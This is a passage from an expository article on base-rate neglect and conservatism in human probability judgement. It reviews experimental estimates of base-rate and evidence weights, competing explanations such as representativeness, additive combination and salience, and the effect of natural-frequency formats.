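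| Whole sample at once | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Whole sample at once, with payment for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| One draw at a time | 0.53 | 0.88 |

All these averages are below 1, so on average people give too little weight to both the base rate and the evidence. Both errors persist when participants are paid. The evidence weight is higher and the base-rate weight lower in paid experiments than in unpaid ones, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

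The evidence weight of c = 0.20 comes from problems with equal priors. It means that people react to a sample as if it were a fifth as strong as it is. This matches the upper end of Edwards's estimate that people need two to five observations to revise their opinion as much as one observation warrants. But c varies between experiments. When participants saw only one chip, it averaged 0.70, and it averaged 0.86 in the experiments that paid them for accuracy.

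Conservatism grows with sample size because people pay more attention to proportions than to counts. Kahneman and Tversky showed this in 1972 with two decks of cards, one with two-thirds of its cards marked X and the other one-third. If 4 of 6 cards drawn are X's, the chance that they came from the first deck is 80%. With 8 of 12 it is 94%, and with 40 of 60 it is almost 100%. The median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%. Other experiments have found some sensitivity to sample size, but too little.

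People also overreact to evidence in some problems. Griffin and Tversky first compared a source that produced a result 60% of the time with one that produced it 25% of the time, and then compared sources with rates of 60% and 50%. In the first case, the median answers ranged from 60% to 90%, while the correct answers were between 95% and 99.9%. In the second, where the evidence barely distinguished the sources, the answers ranged from 55% to 85%, slightly above the correct 54% to 80%. People seem to adjust too little for how informative the evidence is, so they undervalue strong evidence and can overvalue weak evidence.

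Estimating the base-rate weight takes an extra step because c varies so much. The method first uses the equal-prior problems to predict how strongly people would respond to each sample, then measures how far an unequal prior shifts their answers. The pooled estimate is 0.60, with a standard error of 0.066, so it is clearly different from both 0 and 1. People gave the prior too little weight in five of the seven experiments that varied it and too much in the other two.

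With a base rate as low as 1 in 1,000, even partial neglect leads to a large error. For the burglar alarm, someone who reads the evidence perfectly but gives the base rate a weight of 0.60 puts the chance of a break-in at 43%, when it is 4.5%.

The 0.88 in the bottom row also understates the neglect if people treat their latest belief as the starting point for the next, as the experiments tentatively suggest. They would then shrink the weight of the original prior again with every draw, leaving it at 0.88 to the tenth power, or 0.28, after ten draws. Early evidence fades in the same way, so such a person never becomes fully confident however many chips they see. Base-rate weights in the eight papers behind this row range from 0.51 to 1.88.

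People's reluctance to give answers near 0% or 100% probably accounts for part of the effect. It would pull the weights on both the prior and the evidence below 1, even if people neglected neither. But if it were the only cause, two problems with the same correct answer would get the same response, whatever mix of prior and evidence produced that answer. In Griffin and Tversky's pairs of such problems, people gave less extreme answers when the prior was more extreme.

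### Lawyers and engineers in 2025

The same measure can be applied to the lawyer-engineer problem, which a recent survey tested on a much larger sample than the original experiment. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans hundreds of questions, mainly to build "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people. They recruited the sample to match the country's mix of age, sex and ethnicity. Everyone read the description of Jack and used a slider to give the probability that he was an engineer. The average answer was 52.2% among those told the pool contained 30 engineers and 68.0% among those told it contained 70.

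Jack's likelihood ratio cancels, as it did before, so the base-rate weight is the difference between the two groups' log odds divided by the difference that Bayes' rule requires:

w ≈ [log(0.680 / 0.320) − log(0.522 / 0.478)] / log(49 / 9) = (0.754 − 0.087) / 1.695 ≈ 0.39

This assumes that the evidence weight is the same in both groups. Kahneman and Tversky's averages of 50% and 55% give a base-rate weight of 0.201 / 1.695, or about 0.12. When Toubia and colleagues asked their participants again about four weeks later, the averages were 52.4% and 70.7%, which give a base-rate weight of 0.46.

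The replication study lists the engineer problem as the only one of its eleven between-group comparisons that did not reproduce the published result. It states that result as the base rate making no difference, and in the replication the base rate did make some difference. But participants still gave it too little weight. If people with 30 engineers in the pool answer 52%, people with 70 should answer 86%, and they answered 68%. Kahneman and Tversky's original data had not quite shown complete neglect either.

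These weights are a rough guide because they are calculated from the odds of average answers, and averaging can create apparent neglect where there is none. Suppose everyone follows Bayes' rule exactly, but half think men like Jack are ten times as common among engineers as among lawyers, and half think the description tells them nothing. The group averages would then be 56% and 83%, and the formula would give a weight of 0.80, even though everyone's weight is 1. If the second half instead thought men like Jack were ten times as common among lawyers as among engineers, the formula would give 0.35.

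Few people would think Jack, who likes carpentry and mathematical puzzles, is a typical lawyer, so the distortion in the 2025 figure is probably closer to the milder case. It could be larger in the original study's averages, which combine five different descriptions. The answers about Dick are better evidence for that study, since the median was 50% with either pool. Nobody in the 2025 survey saw both pools, even in the repeat, so a weight cannot be calculated for any individual.

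### Two groups of people

Stengård, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, looked at individuals. They had noticed that almost all the evidence for neglect came from problems in which the condition is very rare, the test nearly always detects it, and false alarms are few. The burglar alarm and Harvard medical problems are both of this kind. Neglect causes the largest errors in such problems, because a person who ignores the base rate is nearly certain of something that is very unlikely. If the condition affected half the population, ignoring the base rate would cause no error. The neglect found in earlier studies might therefore have been peculiar to extreme problems.

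Researchers tested people on a broader range of problems than earlier studies had used and fitted models to each participant's answers separately. Base-rate neglect also appeared beyond the narrow range studied before. Participants fell into two clusters, one that ignored the base rate almost entirely and one that took almost full account of it.

The clusters also seemed to reason differently. A Bayesian model best described the people who used the base rate, while a "linear-additive" model, in which a person gives each number in the problem its own weight and adds them up, best described those who ignored it. Bayes' rule involves multiplying, so adding gives badly wrong answers for rare conditions. Stengård and colleagues found little evidence that people used simple rules of thumb, such as giving the test's detection rate as the answer.

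An average weight may therefore not describe any individual. If 60% of people have a base-rate weight of 1 and the other 40% have a weight of 0, the average is 0.60. In the burglar alarm problem, the first group answers 4.5% and the second 98%, which gives an average answer of 42%. If everyone had a weight of 0.60, they would all answer 43%. An experimenter who looked only at averages could not tell these two populations apart. Yet everyone needs some help if they all share the same weight, while in the mixed population only the 40% who ignore the base rate need it. Similarly, a training course that raised the average weight from 0.4 to 0.6 might have raised everyone's weight a little or moved one person in five from 0 to 1.

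A conflict between the base rate and the evidence can split people in a similar way. In another experiment, 62 participants read a personality description, with or without a base rate, and judged whether the person was, for example, a nurse or a doctor. When the base rate and the description agreed, adding the base rate made the answers higher and more alike. When they conflicted, adding it split the answers between people who went with the base rate and people who went against it.

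The division is less tidy in Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, who measured both errors in the same people. They asked 107 participants to draw a histogram showing how likely they thought it was that a bag contained no red chips, 10% red chips, and so on up to 100%. The participants then saw five chips, four red and one blue, and drew a new histogram. By comparing the two, the researchers estimated how much of the first had survived in the second and how many chips the person had in effect counted. (Their base-rate weight mixes a person's stated prior with a flat one, so a value of 0.5 does not mean quite the same as w = 0.5, but 0 still means complete neglect and 1 means none.)

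About 51% of people had a base-rate weight below 0.1, and 18% had one above 0.9. Half were conservative, meaning they gave new evidence too little weight. The correlation between the base-rate and evidence weights was 0.04, so a person's base-rate neglect is almost no help in predicting whether they are also conservative.

Some of this neglect may have been reasonable. Participants had no information about the bag when they drew the first histogram, and on average they drew something fairly flat. Those who had little confidence in that drawing had good reason to drop it after seeing real chips. In a later experiment, Howe and colleagues showed one group a ready-made histogram that matched the average from the first experiment, while another group drew their own again. Among people given the histogram, 26% ignored it, compared with 44% of those who drew their own, and 41% gave it nearly full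 weight, compared with 23%.

So people use a base rate more when somebody states it. In a further condition, the researchers showed participants a histogram with a sharp peak at 80% red, supposedly drawn by an earlier participant who had done the task several times. Of these participants, 39% ignored the histogram, 3% gave it nearly full weight, and 58% were in between. Giving partial weight to a stranger's drawing is arguably sensible, and the result shows that people do not cluster at the two extremes in every task.

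### Was the fallacy oversold?

In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, Koehler argued that the fallacy had been oversold because he found that people almost always use base rates to some extent. He wrote that people use them more when they have learned them from experience, when they can think of them as frequencies, and when the base rate is reliable and more informative than the evidence about the case.

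Koehler was right about the averages, since the pooled weight from the chip experiments and the weight from the 2025 survey are both well above 0. But a weight of 0.4 or 0.6 is still neglect, and it produces large errors for rare events. Some problems also repeatedly produce extreme neglect. In 1987, Murray and colleagues changed the cab problem so that 99% of the cabs belonged to one company and 1% to the other, which makes the right answer about 4%, and they got the same basic result as other studies. If Stengård and colleagues are right about the two clusters, "people almost always use base rates" and "people ignore them" are equally misleading summaries.

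Koehler also argued that Bayes' rule is often the wrong standard. An experimenter who applies it may not have checked that its assumptions hold, or asked what the person was trying to achieve. Outside the laboratory, base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable or out of date. Sometimes a person can ignore them without losing accuracy, because the other evidence already contains the same information. For example, a doctor whose patient reports that half the office has flu learns little more from the regional flu statistics.

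This is a serious objection to the cab problem and to any claim about real hazards based on it. It is much weaker against the chip experiments, where the experimenter actually draws chips from a bag of known contents and asks the participant only for a probability.

In a reply published with Koehler's article, one commentator went further than he had, arguing that the fallacy exists only in experiments that label one fact as the base rate and another as the evidence, and that have people combine them in two steps. Real situations may not divide up this way, and base-rate neglect is undefined in those that don't. A householder who hears from a neighbour that there have been three burglaries on the street this month could treat that as a base rate or as evidence about tonight, and w is undefined unless we decide which it is.

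That is a fair reason not to apply a number like 0.39 outside the laboratory, but the error may still occur there. A clinic, for example, knows roughly how common a disease is among the people it screens and then receives the test result, so both steps occur in practice.

### Using a base rate that no longer matters

A base-rate weight of 1 is correct only while the base rate is still relevant. Besides neglecting relevant base rates, people can make the opposite mistake and keep using a base rate after the evidence has made it irrelevant.

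In experiments from 2017, participants read about a charity that invites people to an event solely because they are doctors or nurses. In the story, more men than women are doctors, and doctors are more likely than nurses to be invited. A man is therefore more likely to be invited than a woman if nobody knows their jobs. Once the charity knows that someone is a nurse, that person's sex makes no difference (P(invited | nurse, man) = P(invited | nurse, woman)), so the right weight for the base rate is 0.

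The participants instead rated a female nurse's chance of an invitation at 5.58 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a male nurse's at 3.70. They gave a male doctor 6.18 and a female doctor 4.36. Ratings followed the same pattern for race, nationality and age. The experiments had 5,138 participants in all.

Participants marked down whoever had the less typical job. This error is called *base rate intrusion*, but it does not seem to be a simple use of the base rate. If participants had merely remembered that men get more invitations, they would have favoured the male nurse as well as the male doctor. Some of them may have judged how likely a man was to be a nurse, which is close to the inverse fallacy.

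The experimenters considered that possibility and wrote a version of the question that was harder to misread. They described the people as distinct individuals, left out the statement that men get more invitations, and stopped mentioning which sex usually does which job. The ratings then nearly matched within each job, at 4.61 for female nurses and 4.46 for male nurses, and 5.51 for female doctors and 5.76 for male doctors. It took all three changes together to get this result. Because one of them removed the explicit base rate, the experiment does not show that people can set aside a base rate they have been given.

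Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, suggests that people may neglect a second base rate, how common the evidence is. If trouble follows one warning sign on 18 of 24 occasions and another on 6 of 8, both signs are right 75% of the time, but people tend to judge the more common one the better predictor. This error is known as the cue-density effect. Shavit treats it as a failure to divide by how often the sign appears, and gives that correction its own weight, alongside the usual weight for how common the outcome is. Nobody has yet tested the central prediction that experiments can estimate the two weights separately.

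## Why do people give base rates too little weight?

Psychologists and economists have proposed at least six explanations of base-rate neglect. Nearly all of them predict the same answer to the cab problem, 80%, so that answer does little to distinguish between them. More useful tests include problems for which the explanations predict different answers, and changes of wording that should matter under one explanation but not another.

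### Similarity in place of probability

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people judge probability by resemblance, which they called representativeness. The number of computer science students has no effect on how much Tom W. resembles one, so people who judge this way ignore it. The same should be true of anything else that changes the probability but not the resemblance, such as sample size.

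The rankings of Tom W.'s likely fields fit this account, and so do the answers about the two decks of cards, which hardly changed with sample size. A large sample with two-thirds X's looks no more like the first deck than a small one does.

But people also neglect base rates when there is no resemblance to judge. In Bar-Hillel's suicide problem, the only evidence is that the suicide rate is three times as high among single people as among married people, and the most common answer still ignored how many people are married. Representativeness also predicts neglect in urn problems, because a green ball looks as if it came from the mostly green urn, however small the chance of picking that urn. In the experiments described below, many people instead ignored the ball and answered with the base rate. *Critiques of the heuristics and biases tradition* makes the related criticism that representativeness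 does not specify in advance which of two opposite expectations people will form about random sequences.

### Base rates that seem to cause something

Tversky and Kahneman thought people use a base rate when it suggests a cause. This would explain why the typical answer to the cab problem fell to 60% when the problem gave each company's share of *accidents* instead of its share of cabs, which only reflects its size. A company with most of the accidents may have reckless drivers.

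In 2007 Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a more exact version. *When does information about causal structure improve statistical reasoning?* (McNair and Feeney, 2014) describes it in three steps: people build a mental model of what causes what, attach the numbers in the problem to it, and then calculate. In the usual mammogram problem, people go wrong at the second step. Cancer causes positive results, so the test's detection rate has an obvious place in the model. But when people are told only that 15% of women without cancer test positive, with no cause for those results, they don't know where to put the number.

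If this is right, naming a cause for the false positives should help people answer correctly, even when it makes the arithmetic longer. Krynski and Tenenbaum told everyone that 1% of women have breast cancer and that 80% of those women test positive. They told one group that 15% of women without cancer also test positive. They told the other that 30% of women have a benign cyst and that half of these test positive. In both versions, a woman who tests positive has about a 5% chance of having cancer. Roughly 15% of the first group got the answer exactly right, compared with 45% of the second. About 30% of the first group's answers neglected the base rate, compared with under 10% of the second's.

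Later attempts to show that naming a cause helps have been disappointing. McNair and Feeney gave 126 people in Belfast either the original problems or a new version that kept the 15% figure and added that benign cysts caused those results. Using Krynski and Tenenbaum's own materials and scoring, they found no significant difference between the groups. Across three further problems, people who were told the cause averaged about 0.6 or 0.7 roughly correct answers, compared with 0.3 for people who were not. The new version worked about as well as the one with separate figures for cysts, so any benefit seems to come from mentioning a cause, not from the extra numbers. In an earlier experiment, in which people also had to remember a pattern of dots, naming a cause reduced base-rate neglect but did not produce more correct answers.

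McNair and Feeney suspect that their participants were less numerate than the original ones, and a later pair of experiments found that causal information helped only people who understood basic probability. Hayes, Ngo and colleagues (2018), in *Causal explanation improves judgment under uncertainty, but rarely in a Bayesian way*, found no increase in correct answers either. Some kinds of causal explanation did make the errors smaller, but for several reasons, some of which had little to do with Bayes' rule. Apparently a person who learns about cysts can realise that a positive result is less alarming than it looked, and lower their estimate without calculating anything.

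The accident-rate finding has not always been replicated. Kopp (2025), in *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context*, gave 48 people the standard cab problem and a version that stated how many of each company's drivers had been involved in hit-and-run accidents. The change made no detectable difference, and the data favoured leaving it out of the statistical model by about ten to one. Everyone saw both versions in the same booklet, which may have encouraged them to treat the two alike. Still, giving a base rate an obvious causal meaning is evidently not enough to make people use it.

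### Reading a conditional probability backwards

If people commit the inverse fallacy, their answers should equal the detection rate and should not change with the false alarm rate. A person who neglects only the base rate still takes the false alarm rate into account.

The cab problem cannot separate the inverse fallacy from complete neglect of the base rate, because the witness is equally accurate with both colours, so both errors give 80%. A mammogram problem from 1995, which McNair and Feeney quote, separates them a little better. In it, 1% of women have cancer, the test detects 80% of cases, and 9.6% of healthy women test positive. The right answer is 7.8%, while the inverse fallacy gives 80% and complete neglect gives 89%. Krynski and Tenenbaum thought many people subtract the false positive rate from the detection rate, which gives 70%. Most participants answered between 70% and 90%,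 a range that includes all three errors. Krynski and Tenenbaum's own scoring counted any answer above this difference as base-rate neglect, so it cannot distinguish the inverse fallacy from neglect either.

Stengård and colleagues used problems with a wider range of numbers and found little sign of people repeating the detection rate. The doctors David Eddy questioned did give answers close to it, so the fallacy of reversing a conditional probability may well explain some answers to medical problems. It cannot explain answers to the suicide problem, which contains no conditional probability.

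### Adding instead of multiplying

Peter Juslin and several colleagues have argued that people give base rates too little weight because they combine numbers by adding or averaging, which is easier than multiplying.

Suppose someone facing the burglar alarm problem answers with a weighted sum, giving the base rate a weight of 0.3 and the detection rate a weight of 0.7. With a break-in on 1 night in 1,000, their answer is 0.3 × 0.1% + 0.7 × 95%, or 66.5%. If break-ins were ten times as common, they would answer 66.8%, while the right answer would rise from 4.5% to 32%. This person gives the base rate nearly a third of the total weight, yet seems to ignore it completely. Adding one percentage point to the base rate always changes a weighted sum by the same amount, but under Bayes' rule it changes the answer a great deal when the event is rare and hardly at all when it is common.

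Averaging also explains the moderation effect, in which Griffin and Tversky's participants became less sure of source A after seeing evidence for it. Someone who averages a prior of 90% with a lower number gets a result below 90%. When two witnesses agreed, most of Bar-Hillel's participants likewise gave the average of the witnesses' accuracy rates.

The best direct support comes from Stengård and colleagues, who found that an additive model described the people who ignored the base rate better than a Bayesian model did. But if those people gave the base rate almost no weight, the additive model may fit well mostly because of how they combined the detection rate with the false alarm rate. The fit would then not explain why they gave the base rate so little weight.

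### Fast intuition and slow correction

Another explanation divides thinking into a fast, effortless kind and a slow kind that needs concentration. On the most common version, a personality sketch brings a stereotype to mind at once, and people use the base rate only if they stop to reason, which they usually don't. In 2007 Barbey and Sloman favoured a version in which quick associations fail to represent how the groups in the problem fit inside one another. *The effect of base rate, careful analysis, and the distinction between decisions* (2007), a commentary on their article, objected that associations can also make people give base rates too much weight, and suggested that the direction of the error depends on whether people learn the rates from experience or from a description.

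If base rates need slow thought, they should not influence quick answers. Researchers first looked for such an influence by comparing problems where the stereotype and the base rate agree with ones where they conflict. People take longer over the conflicting problems, feel less confident, and look back at the important parts more often, even when they go on to answer with the stereotype. They must therefore have registered the base rate at some level. A sceptic can reply that these experiments asked people to reason carefully, and that slow thinking had detected the conflict.

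Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*, tried to avoid this problem by telling people which kind of answer to give. They used a rapid-response task that reduces each problem to a few short sentences. A participant would read that a study contained IT engineers and boxers, then that Participant A was strong, then that there were 995 engineers and 5 boxers, with two seconds for each. They told participants to judge by belief, meaning the stereotype, on some trials and by statistics on others. Base rates are irrelevant to a judgement by belief, so if using base rates requires slow thought, they should not interfere with that judgement.

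Base rates interfered with people's judgements when they were told to go by belief. Zhu and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how well it followed the instruction, and the average was 84 when the base rate agreed with the stereotype and 65 when it conflicted. People also took longer over the conflicting problems, about 7.3 seconds compared with 6.1. When people were told to go by statistics, a conflicting stereotype interfered in the same way, lowering the average from 82 to 57. These problems described groups of 995 and 5, but two further experiments found smaller effects of the same kind with groups of 700 and 300 and of 70 and 30.

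The result is evidence against the idea that people register the base rate only when they deliberate. It is weaker evidence that they process it intuitively, because six or seven seconds is long enough for a little deliberate thought. Zhu and colleagues set no deadline, though they suggest adding strict time pressure.

The experiment with 62 participants and the nurse-or-doctor descriptions did use time pressure. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, with a reminder after 12 seconds, and then took as long as they liked over a final answer. The base rate already affected the first answers, and people who saw it responded as quickly as people who did not. Extra time produced little correction. When the base rate and the description conflicted, about 30% of the final answers had moved towards the base rate and 23% away from it. People seem to have used the extra time to decide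 which information to trust.

### Attention to what stands out

In *How People Use Statistics*, Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2026) ask why people seem to give the base rate too much weight in urn problems but too readily ignore it in the cab problem. They apply the idea from *Salience*, which three of the five wrote, to statistics. They think people focus on whichever feature of a problem stands out and use only the numbers that go with it.

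They gave an urn problem and a cab problem the same numbers. In the urn wording, urn A is 80% green and 20% blue, and urn B is the reverse. A computer picks A with a probability of 25% and B with a probability of 75%, then draws a green ball. In the cab wording, 25% of the city's cabs are Green and 75% are Blue, and a witness who identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time says the cab was Green. The chance that the ball came from A, or that the cab was Green, is

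(0.25 × 0.80) / (0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20) = 0.20 / 0.35 ≈ 57%

Participants earned a bonus for coming within five points of the correct answer. The average answer to the urn problem was 52%, which was close to correct, but individual answers clustered at 25%, 50% and 80%. In the cab version, the cluster at 50% almost disappeared and many more people answered about 80%. When the same people solved both problems, much of the shift came from those who used the base rate for the urns and the witness's accuracy for the cabs.

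In Bordalo and colleagues' model, a person who looks at only some features in effect answers a different question:

| What the person attends to | The question they answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of urn | How likely was the computer to pick A? | 25% |
| The colour of the ball | How much more readily does A give green than B does? | 80% |
| The match between ball and urn | How often does a ball have its urn's main colour? | 80% |
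| The choice of urn and the colour | How likely is a green ball from A, compared with one from B? | 57% |
| None of these | Could it be either? | 50% |

In the model, two things determine which feature draws the most attention. One is *contrast*, or how strongly a feature favours one possibility over the other. It is calculated as the difference between the two probabilities divided by their sum. For the choice of urn this is (0.75 − 0.25) / 1 = 0.5, and for the colour it is (0.80 − 0.20) / 1 = 0.6. For the correct combination of the two, which compares 0.20 with 0.15, it is 0.05 / 0.35 = 0.14. Its contrast is lowest because the base rate and the ball's colour favour different urns and nearly cancel.

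The other factor is *prominence*, or how readily the wording brings a feature to mind. The urn question asks whether the ball came from "A" or "B", which draws attention to the choice of urn. The cab problem describes how often the witness's report matches the cab and then asks whether the cab was the colour he named, which draws attention to the accuracy of his report. The model averages prominence over the features a person attends to, so adding a second, less prominent feature makes the combined view less attractive and makes it hard to attend to both. Each person adopts the view with the most contrast and prominence, plus a random element that differs between people.

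### Changing what stands out

To test contrast, Bordalo and colleagues kept the base rate at 15% and made the ball more informative by raising the likelihood from 70% to 90%. The share of people who answered with the base rate fell from 33% to 23%, the share who answered with the likelihood rose, and the share who answered in between barely rose. Better evidence about the ball therefore made some people drop the base rate altogether. If people had been combining the two numbers, even badly, everyone's answer should have risen slightly.

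To test the effect of prominence, they changed the wording of the problems but kept the numbers. In one version they called the urns the Green Jar and the Blue Jar, and explained that a marble matched the colour of its jar about 80% of the time. The ratio of people who answered with the likelihood to people who answered with the base rate was 0.8 in the ordinary wording and 2.2 in the new wording, even though the problem was still about marbles in jars, with no witness or accident. They also rewrote the cab problem to play down the witness, describing him as "very unreliable" and right "only about 80% of the time". More people then answered with the base rate. This is a weaker test, because a sensible participant might take "very unreliable" as a reason to trust the witness less than 80% accuracy would warrant.

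Bordalo and colleagues also changed the question very slightly, asking for the probability that the ball came from A instead of the probability that it came from A versus B. The share of people who answered 20% rose from 7% to 19%. These people had multiplied 25% by 80% and left out the green balls in urn B. Their answer is below the base rate, even though a green ball is evidence for A. Bordalo and colleagues had predicted this answer from the model, and they think nobody had described it before.

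Other versions of the experiment used more balls. Five green balls and four blue ones are as informative as a single green ball, because four of each colour cancel out, so the right answer is still 57%. But the share of people who answered with the base rate rose from 27% to 40%. With two green balls, the right answer is 84%, but the average answer was 53%, barely higher than with one.

This explanation would be circular if attention were inferred only from people's answers. So after each problem, participants explained in their own words how they had reached their answer, then picked the features they had considered from a list. A language model coded which features the explanations mentioned. People who picked only the choice of urn from the list were 42 percentage points more likely than others to have answered with the base rate. Mentioning only the urn in their explanation as well added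 another 17 points. When the wording stressed the match between marble and jar, the share who attended only to the match rose from 7% to 18%, and the share who attended to both urn and colour fell from 22% to 4%.

People gave these reports after answering, and someone who has just written 25% may well tick "the chance of picking urn A" to be consistent. Bordalo and colleagues reply that attention to the match also predicted answers, even though the match has no number of its own in the ordinary urn problem. The experiments on wording are better evidence because the researchers changed the feature first and the answers then changed.

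The model's weak point is that it doesn't determine how prominent a feature will be before anyone has seen the wording. Bordalo and colleagues chose the match feature because Kahneman and Tversky's work on similarity suggested it, and they rely on intuition and measurement to decide what a new wording brings to mind. The model also leaves many answers unexplained, since between 68% and 78% of answers, depending on the version, fell on one of the numbers it predicts.

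### Kopp's students

Kopp gave the urn and cab problems the same numbers in 1988, for a diploma thesis at the University of Konstanz under Gigerenzer and Hell, but did not publish the results until 2025. The 48 participants, nearly all students, each solved twelve problems with base rates between 10% and 20% and accuracy rates between 70% and 85%. Bordalo and colleagues later matched the numbers in the two problems too, and believed they were the first to do so.

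With one piece of evidence, the correct answers averaged 38%. The students' answers averaged 38% or 44% on the urn problems, depending on how Kopp presented the figures, and between 60% and 77% on the cab problems. With three balls or three independent witnesses, the correct average was 88%. Answers to the cab problems rose to between 71% and 84%, but answers to the urn problems stayed at about 36% to 41%, so the students' nearly correct answers with one ball don't show that they were reasoning as Bayesians. Part of the reason for these averages is that some people gave the base rate as their answer to the urn problems, and many gave the witness's accuracy as their answer to the cab problems.

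Kopp also explains the split by attention, but as a limited supply that people divide between the two sources. In the notation of the weights w and c, the base-rate weight and the evidence weight must add up to 1:

log posterior odds = w × log prior odds + (1 − w) × log likelihood ratio

Wording a problem in terms of urns raises w, and wording it in terms of cabs lowers it. Bayesian reasoning requires both weights to be 1, which this equation does not allow, so Kopp adds a version in which they can total anything up to 2. The simple version fits Kopp's own urn results poorly. A rough calculation from the average answers gives a w of about 0.54 with one ball and 0.77 with three, but the split between the weights should not have changed much, because both problems used the same kind of wording.

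### Which explanations fit clustered, unstable answers?

Representativeness and the inverse fallacy can each explain why some people answer 80%, but not why others answer 25%. Adding predicts answers between the two. Someone who gave 25% a weight of 0.3 and 80% a weight of 0.7 would answer 63.5% to Bordalo and colleagues' problem, but so few people answer in that region that most are very unlikely to be adding. Kopp's equation also gives in-between answers unless attention goes almost entirely to one side.

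The theory of slow correction predicts two clusters, one of people who stop at their first impression and one of people who go on to use the base rate. It also predicts that more time should move people towards the base rate, but more time moved some towards it and others away from it. Nor does the theory explain why people should correct themselves more often in urn problems than in cab problems.

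Causal relevance is a more plausible explanation for that difference. Picking an urn is the first step in producing a green ball, whereas the share of Green cabs in a city does not cause anyone to run over a pedestrian. But answers still shifted towards the likelihood when Bordalo and colleagues described the marbles as matching their jars, even though the causal story stayed the same.

Of the six explanations, only attention to salient features predicts both the clusters and the movement between them. It may also help explain the two groups that Stengård and colleagues found. People who used the base rate in one of Bordalo and colleagues' problems tended to use it again in a similar one, but many switched when the wording changed. In the nurse-or-doctor experiment, where first answers to conflicting problems averaged either about 10% or about 92% agreement with the base rate, three-quarters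 of the participants gave at least one answer of each kind. Someone who neglects the base rate in one set of problems may therefore use it in another.

People who notice both the base rate and the evidence may still combine them incorrectly. Across six versions of Bordalo and colleagues' urn and cab problems, participants who reported attending to both were only 13 percentage points more likely than others to come within five points of the correct answer. Many of them may have combined the numbers in some other way, and Juslin's additive rule is a reasonable guess.

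## Do frequency formats, training or feedback reduce base-rate neglect?

Giving people counts instead of percentages, the best-known remedy for base-rate neglect, helps roughly one person in five. Brief training can help more, at least in the short run. Experience helps less than one might expect, because people who start with a confident wrong answer may barely change it after seeing 200 outcomes.

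### The same problem in percentages and in counts

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, used the mammogram problem with a base rate of 1%, a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 9.6%. In percentages, the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer is:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

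Now suppose 1,000 women go for screening. Ten have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 have a positive mammogram. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also have a positive mammogram. How many of the women with a positive mammogram have cancer?

8 / (8 + 95) = 8 / 103 ≈ 7.8%

When a problem gives counts, its writer has already subtracted 1% from 100% to find the share of healthy women and multiplied the size of each group by its rate of positive results. The reader only has to add two whole numbers and divide.

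The calculation also no longer needs the base rate, since 8/103 doesn't use the fact that 10 women in 1,000 have cancer. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine a doctor in a society without writing, who has seen 8 patients with both a certain symptom and a disease, and 95 with the symptom alone. She can judge the next patient correctly without remembering how common the disease is, so they call neglecting the base rate "perfectly rational" in her position. A correct answer to the version with counts therefore doesn't show that someone has learned to give base rates their proper weight, because that version doesn't require it.

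This works only if all the counts come from one population. "80 of 100 women with cancer" and "96 of 1,000 women without cancer" are also counts, but each has its own denominator, so the reader still has to bring in the 1% base rate and multiply.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage analysed several thousand solutions to problems of this kind. They called a solution Bayesian only if the number was right and the written working showed a valid method. When the problems gave counts, up to 50% of solutions met this standard. In a later paper (1999), they reported 46% for physicians.

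Other researchers have mostly found smaller benefits. In *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, McDowell and Jacobs (2016) set out to reconcile twenty years of experiments. In their finished meta-analysis, published in 2017, an average of 4% of people solved the problems when given percentages and 24% when given natural frequencies. The benefit also varies across studies. In one study of 342 college students, it was mainly those who were good with numbers who benefited, and frequency wording did not help Kopp's students.

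### Why most people still fail

In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) examined how the 76% who fail such problems try to solve them. They gave 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of them training to teach mathematics, one problem in percentages and one in counts, and asked them to write out their working. In one of the problems, 10 of 100,000 people are addicted to heroin, and all 10 have fresh needle pricks. So do 190 of the 99,990 people who are not addicted. The proportion of people with needle pricks who are addicted is therefore 10 out of 200, or 5%.

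About half the students (49%) who had a problem in counts turned the counts back into probabilities before they calculated anything. Only 18% of those with a problem in percentages went the other way. How they calculated made far more difference than how the problem presented the numbers:

| Numbers in the problem | Numbers the student used | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Counts | 61% |
| Percentages | Counts | 53% |
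| Percentages | Percentages | 13% |
| Counts | Percentages | 9% |

A student who converts "190 out of 99,990" into 0.19% turns the problem back into its harder form and may make a mistake in the conversion. Weber and colleagues think students do this mostly out of habit. German schools teach probability with percentages and fractions, and textbooks often convert to them even when an exercise starts with counts. In 1942, Abraham Luchins used puzzles about measuring water in jars to show that people who have practised a complicated method often keep using it when a simple one would do. Some students may also feel that counting isn't proper mathematics.

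However, the students chose their own method, so those who stayed with counts may already have seen the answer. General mathematical ability doesn't seem to explain the choice. Students preparing to teach at academic secondary schools solved 50% of the problems, against 21% for everyone else, but they used counts no more often (32% against 35%). Ability could still have affected the choice within each group. The wording may also have mattered, because Weber and colleagues asked for a "proportion", which invites a percentage more than the usual question does ("how many out of how many?"). Fewer people may therefore convert counts to percentages in other experiments. Of the students who worked with the counts as given, 39% still got the answer wrong.

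Results from children give some support to the idea that habit is to blame, because children have had fewer lessons in probability. Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, describes a study of 135 children in Beijing. When the problems used counts, most sixth-graders found the exact answer, as did a third of fifth-graders and a sixth of fourth-graders. When the problems used percentages, no child solved any of them. Problems written for children may be easier in other ways, so these results don't establish that sixth-graders reason better than adults.

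### Why do counts help at all?

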